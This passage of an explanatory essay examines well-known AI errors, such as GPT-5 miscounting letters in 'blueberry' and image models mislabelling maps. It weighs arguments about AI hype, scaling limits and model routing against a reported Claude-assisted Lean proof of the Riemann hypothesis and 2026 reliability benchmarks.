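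Readers of Language Log's *AI image (mis)labelling* (2026) worked out part of what had gone wrong. The coloured areas did not match any national borders, and one reader with an atlas identified them as drainage basins, areas of land that drain into a particular river or lake. The area labelled Uganda surrounded Lake Victoria, so it included part of the real Uganda. The area labelled Nigeria roughly matched the Lake Chad basin.

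Unlike the labels on the August 2025 maps, all six names belonged to real countries. That may have made the errors easier to overlook. Anyone who can read English will notice "Gelahbrin", but a reader has to know roughly where Nigeria is to notice that its label is in the wrong place.

Tests of newer models also show a gap between how a picture looks and whether it is accurate. In *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise*, a June 2026 benchmark of science illustrations, GPT Image 2, the model behind Images 2.0, had the highest score of nine models for following instructions, at 0.66 out of 1, compared with 0.60 for GPT Image 1.5. The two were almost level on semantic precision, at 0.70 and 0.69.

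Planning a picture before drawing it does not always make it more accurate. *SciDiagBench* (October 2026) compared plain image generation with PaperBanana, a system that plans a diagram's content first. In some categories, PaperBanana's content was less accurate than that of plain generation, possibly because the planning step lost details. Its diagrams could look plausible while showing incorrect scientific relations.

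OpenAI released its latest image model, Images 2.5, on 8 September 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) says that pictures containing real-world information are now more accurate, but gives no error rates for labels or maps.

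## What the errors were used to argue about AI hype and ability

Healy used the errors to criticize how companies sell AI. Marcus saw them as signs of a basic weakness in language models that more computing power would not fix. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, thought the problem was that users did not know which model they were getting.

### Hype and blame

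In an update to his blog post, Healy called tools like GPT-5 "amazing in lots of ways". He objected to companies that sell a chatbot to the world, or impose it on their employees, as a genius that understands ordinary language, and then take offence when people laugh at its failures on trivial tasks. He wrote that a company cannot "borrow charisma from all the hype" and then blame every failure on the naivety of people who believed it.

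Keegan thought the mistakes might be understandable in a "technical preview", but OpenAI was bringing in $1 billion a month and selling its models to schools, hospitals, law firms and government agencies. It also promoted GPT-5 as its best model yet for health questions, while cautioning that the model does not replace a medical professional. Keegan did not report any errors in these settings, and a miscounted letter is not evidence of bad medical advice. The worry is that GPT-5 was confident and wrong on a question where anyone could see the mistake, while a patient asking about a drug usually can't tell if the answer is wrong.

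OpenAI's livestream also contained errors. Landymore (2025), in *GPT-5 Launch Demo Plagued With Catastrophically Dumb Errors*, described a bar chart of coding scores in which the bar for GPT-5, which scored 52.8%, was nearly twice as tall as the bar for o3, an earlier reasoning model that scored 69.1%. The o3 bar was the same height as the bar for GPT-4o, which scored 30.8%. Altman called the error a "mega chart screwup", and OpenAI corrected the charts in its launch post. The errors are poor evidence about the model, because OpenAI had not said whether GPT-5 made the charts, but they are better evidence about the marketing, which used the charts to show how good GPT-5 was.

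OpenAI's defenders could reply that people shouldn't take the PhD-level claim so literally. Experts make silly mistakes, and Altman may only have meant that GPT-5 knows as much about a subject as someone with a doctorate. This is a fair reading of the softer versions of the claim, but it is harder to reconcile with "expert in anything". One failure is enough to refute a claim about everything, though not a claim about what a model is usually like. Altman had also called GPT-5 a "significant step along the path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence), which invited people to test it on all kinds of tasks.

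OpenAI could also point to the warning below ChatGPT's text box: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The warning is accurate, and it means OpenAI did not promise perfect answers. But it is the same for every question, so users can't tell from it which tasks are risky. Most people would probably guess that an expert in anything is more reliable on spelling than on tax law.

Healy's criticism fits some of GPT-5's defenders better than it fits OpenAI. People replying to him on social media advised him to reword his prompt, while Altman blamed the router for the model's poor first day. OpenAI did not immediately answer Keegan's request for comment. The company benefited from the hype, but there is little sign that it blamed users for believing the hype.

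Even if GPT-5 miscounted only because it processes text as tokens, the criticism of the marketing would still apply, since OpenAI had led users to expect something better.

### Do the errors reveal a limit on ability?

Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks, the type of system behind language models, work well on material like their training data and badly on material that differs too much from it. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. In his article on the launch, Marcus recalled writing in 1998 that general rules are everywhere in language and reasoning. His experiments at the time showed that neural networks could not reliably extend such rules beyond their training examples.

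Letter counting follows a general rule, so someone who can count the r's in "strawberry" can count any letter in any word, including an invented one. A system that has only memorized answers will do well on famous examples and fail on other words.

Marcus relied mainly on other examples, though. GPT-5 still had trouble following the rules of chess, and it mislabelled the parts of objects in pictures. He also cited a new study from Arizona State University, which described models' step-by-step reasoning as "a brittle mirage" that vanishes outside the training distribution. Marcus conceded that GPT-5 was "not a terrible model" and had answered several of his first questions correctly.

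Marcus concluded that "pure scaling", making models bigger and training them on more data, would not produce AGI. He wanted researchers to give a chance to neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He also wanted this approach to include explicit models of the world.

OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, disagreed. "Our scaling laws still hold," he said in an interview that Axios quoted. Scaling laws are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. Lightcap saw no evidence of diminishing returns from pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. He added that OpenAI was only starting to explore post-training, the later stage that produces its reasoning models.

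Marcus and Lightcap were partly arguing about different things. Scaling laws usually predict a model's average error on text, so they can hold even when the model fails at particular tasks. And a company that expects large gains from post-training is not relying on pure scaling in Marcus's sense.

The blueberry miscount fits Marcus's theory in one respect, because GPT-5 Chat was perfect on the famous word, "strawberry", but poor on "blueberry". But most of the other models in Woolf's tests, which are also neural networks, got both words right. This doesn't prove that they had learned the general rule, as Woolf tested only two words.

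Some defenders of GPT-5 compared the question to an optical illusion. Two grey squares of the same shade can look different because of how human vision handles shadows, but nobody concludes that humans are stupid. On this view, a question about letters exploits the way a model receives text and reveals little about its intelligence. One defender claimed to have watched a French mathematician with a PhD miscount the e's in an English sentence.

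The comparison fits ChatGPT's first wrong answer, but it fits the rest of Healy's conversation less well. A person who doubts an illusion can cover the surrounding picture and compare the two squares directly. Healy gave ChatGPT similar help by putting spaces between the letters, and it still answered three. People can also be stubborn about what they see. In 2015, people online disagreed about the colours of a dress in a photograph, and some kept arguing after seeing other pictures of it. But an expert who knew about a blind spot would check before answering, and ChatGPT could have checked by writing out the letters first.

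Another common reply was that critics were cherry-picking. Meyer, in *The GPT-5 Launch Was Concerning*, had reproduced the miscount and was unimpressed by the launch, but he still thought it was "stupid" to pick out this one failure and declare that AGI was never coming. He did admit that the failure "leads to doubts". He was more disturbed that OpenAI had used its livestream to announce new chat colours, some only for paying users, which he saw as a sign that the company had run out of ideas.

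Meyer's inference is right. Users chose the blueberry question because they expected a model to fail it, so it is no more representative of GPT-5's ability than a problem OpenAI chose because GPT-5 could solve it.

Willison, who had early access to GPT-5, called it his new favourite model, "competent" and "occasionally impressive", but not a dramatic departure from earlier ones, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 met with mixed reviews, confusion in first day*. This is only one programmer's opinion, but it covers more than spelling and is more useful to a prospective user than the "blueberry" miscount. Marcus also thought GPT-5 was a modest improvement, but he drew much more sweeping conclusions from that.

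### Which GPT-5 were people judging?

On 9 August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Mollick as saying that people who asked "GPT-5" a question sometimes got "the best available AI" and sometimes "one of the worst AIs available", and that the model might even change within a single conversation. To avoid this, Mollick said, users had to pay for model switching and know to choose GPT-5 Thinking or the more powerful GPT-5 Pro.

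Mollick pointed to a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, in which GPT-5 came first with high reasoning effort but below GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with minimal reasoning. "One of the worst" is an exaggeration, since many models were weaker than GPT-4.1. The ranking is only a rough guide to ChatGPT's fast model, GPT-5 Chat. Still, the gap was large for a single product name.

This helps explain why sensible people disagreed so strongly about GPT-5. A programmer who had chosen GPT-5 Thinking and a free user with a quick question could both describe their experience accurately and reach opposite conclusions. It also makes the PhD-level claim harder to assess, since it might have been roughly true of the reasoning model on some subjects while the fast model fell well short.

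OpenAI had a reasonable case for choosing models automatically. Few people want to choose a model before asking a simple question, and a long chain of reasoning would waste time and computing power on it. But ChatGPT could still have shown users which model it had chosen. OpenAI seems to have accepted this. Axios reported that the company planned to make the interface show more clearly which model had written each response. Altman also promised more access to reasoning and the return of older models.

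A label naming the model that made the mistake might have saved Healy's readers a good deal of argument, though it would not have corrected the count.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library had verified the proof.

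The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said the proof was 17.4 million lines long. At a dinner the night before the news, someone had asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he had replied that one could no longer be sure. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) ironically used "stochastic parrots", a dismissive term for language models from 2021. Some readers missed the irony and scolded him for insulting the models.

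The proof shows that a failure to count two b's is a bad basis for predicting what AI will achieve, although in August 2025 it was tempting to argue from it that such a system could not do expert work. The proof does not make Altman's claim about GPT-5 true in hindsight, because it involved much newer models from another company.

When GPT-5 launched, Keegan had suggested that the unevenness arises because mathematics and programming have strict rules and consistent training examples, so models become more accurate at them. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole explanation, because letter counting has strict rules too. A one-line program can check the answer, which should make it an easy skill to train.

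Marcus's claim about scaling alone is a separate matter. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that AI had not achieved it alone. Alpöge had guided the work for months. He and Claude also relied on Lean, which Marcus described as a symbolic AI system, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over several years.

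Marcus is right that the proof cannot show that scaling alone leads to AGI, because it did not come from scaling alone. Combining a neural network with a symbolic system is also close to what he had recommended in 2025. But Lean mainly checked the proof, and Alpöge and Claude still had to find it.

The proof is harder to reconcile with his broader claim that language models cannot generalize far beyond their training data. Nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before, so Claude could not have memorized a proof. Two days after the announcement, Marcus wrote that he had not heard of any new techniques or concepts in the proof, which by his own figure ran to 250,000 pages. Even if it contains only known techniques, combining them to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years is considerable generalization.

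A more modest version of his view is still plausible. Models may generalize well where a computer can check the answers and less well elsewhere. Marcus compared the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, which led to little outside chess. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, drew a more alarming conclusion in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including the development of better AI. Both men think checking was essential, and they disagree mainly about how much can be checked.

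### Easy questions in 2026

Four days after the proof, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of how reliably AI models answer simple questions. They began by collecting the kind of post that had made "blueberry" famous, searching X and Reddit for elementary errors that users had shared after the release of new models. These included errors in counting and arithmetic, and errors on questions with a false premise. The researchers left out image generation, so the exam has no equivalent of the "Onegon" map.

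They then wrote new questions that were easy to explain and easy for people to answer, and that would make a model look absurd if it failed. They gave each question to five models, four times each, and kept it only if any model got it wrong at least once. The exam is therefore deliberately harder for AI than a random sample of easy questions.

The final version has 544 questions in 136 families, each consisting of four close variants. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) explained that a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on four attempts each. One mistake in 16 answers means failure. The top five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the most, 92.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7%,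 and the weakest model passed 18.6%.

Arithmetic partly explains the lower scores. If a model had a 97% chance of getting each answer right, independently of the others, it would pass only about 61% of families (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The best models did much better than this, so their mistakes must have been concentrated in certain families. When Kelly and colleagues required only one success in four attempts, the same five models solved every family, which shows that they could answer the questions they had missed, though not every time.

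Such a small error rate can matter a lot when a model works through a long task by itself. Rojas (2026) pointed out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that errors compound from step to step. A model that is 97% accurate per step and can't correct its mistakes would fail about half of 23-step tasks.

The questions were chosen for being easy for people, but according to Faisal, the human raters who checked them averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' scores.

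Outsiders can't easily tell whether the exam includes letter counting, because Google has kept 432 of the 544 questions private. One public question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model has to find letters by position to answer it, but it gets them from a picture instead of text tokens. Letter counting would fit well among the exam's 32 text questions about manipulating symbols strictly by rule.

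The exact blueberry question is unlikely to be in the exam, since the researchers wrote new questions. If the exam has no letter-counting questions at all, that may be a sign of progress, because the researchers would have discarded any question that all five screening models answered correctly every time.

Models have also improved at trick questions in text. SimpleBench contains more than 200 multiple-choice questions meant to be easier for people than for AI. Nine people averaged 83.7%. The developers stated on the benchmark's website that these people had outperformed every model tested, including Claude Fable with 81.9%, but have since crossed out this claim. Nine people are too few for a precise human score, but the gap between people and the best models has evidently become small or disappeared.

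AI models now have more trouble with pictures than with text. In *Humanity's First Exam*, visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects alone accounted for 23%. Extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

*HumanSightBench* (2026), a harder test of visual perception, found much lower scores for counting, from 4.6% to 27.5% depending on the model. At one stage, all eight models had failed the same 461 of its 2,876 questions in all three runs. GPT-6-Astra had a better overall score than the Chinese model Qwen-3.8-Max but was worse at perceiving colours.
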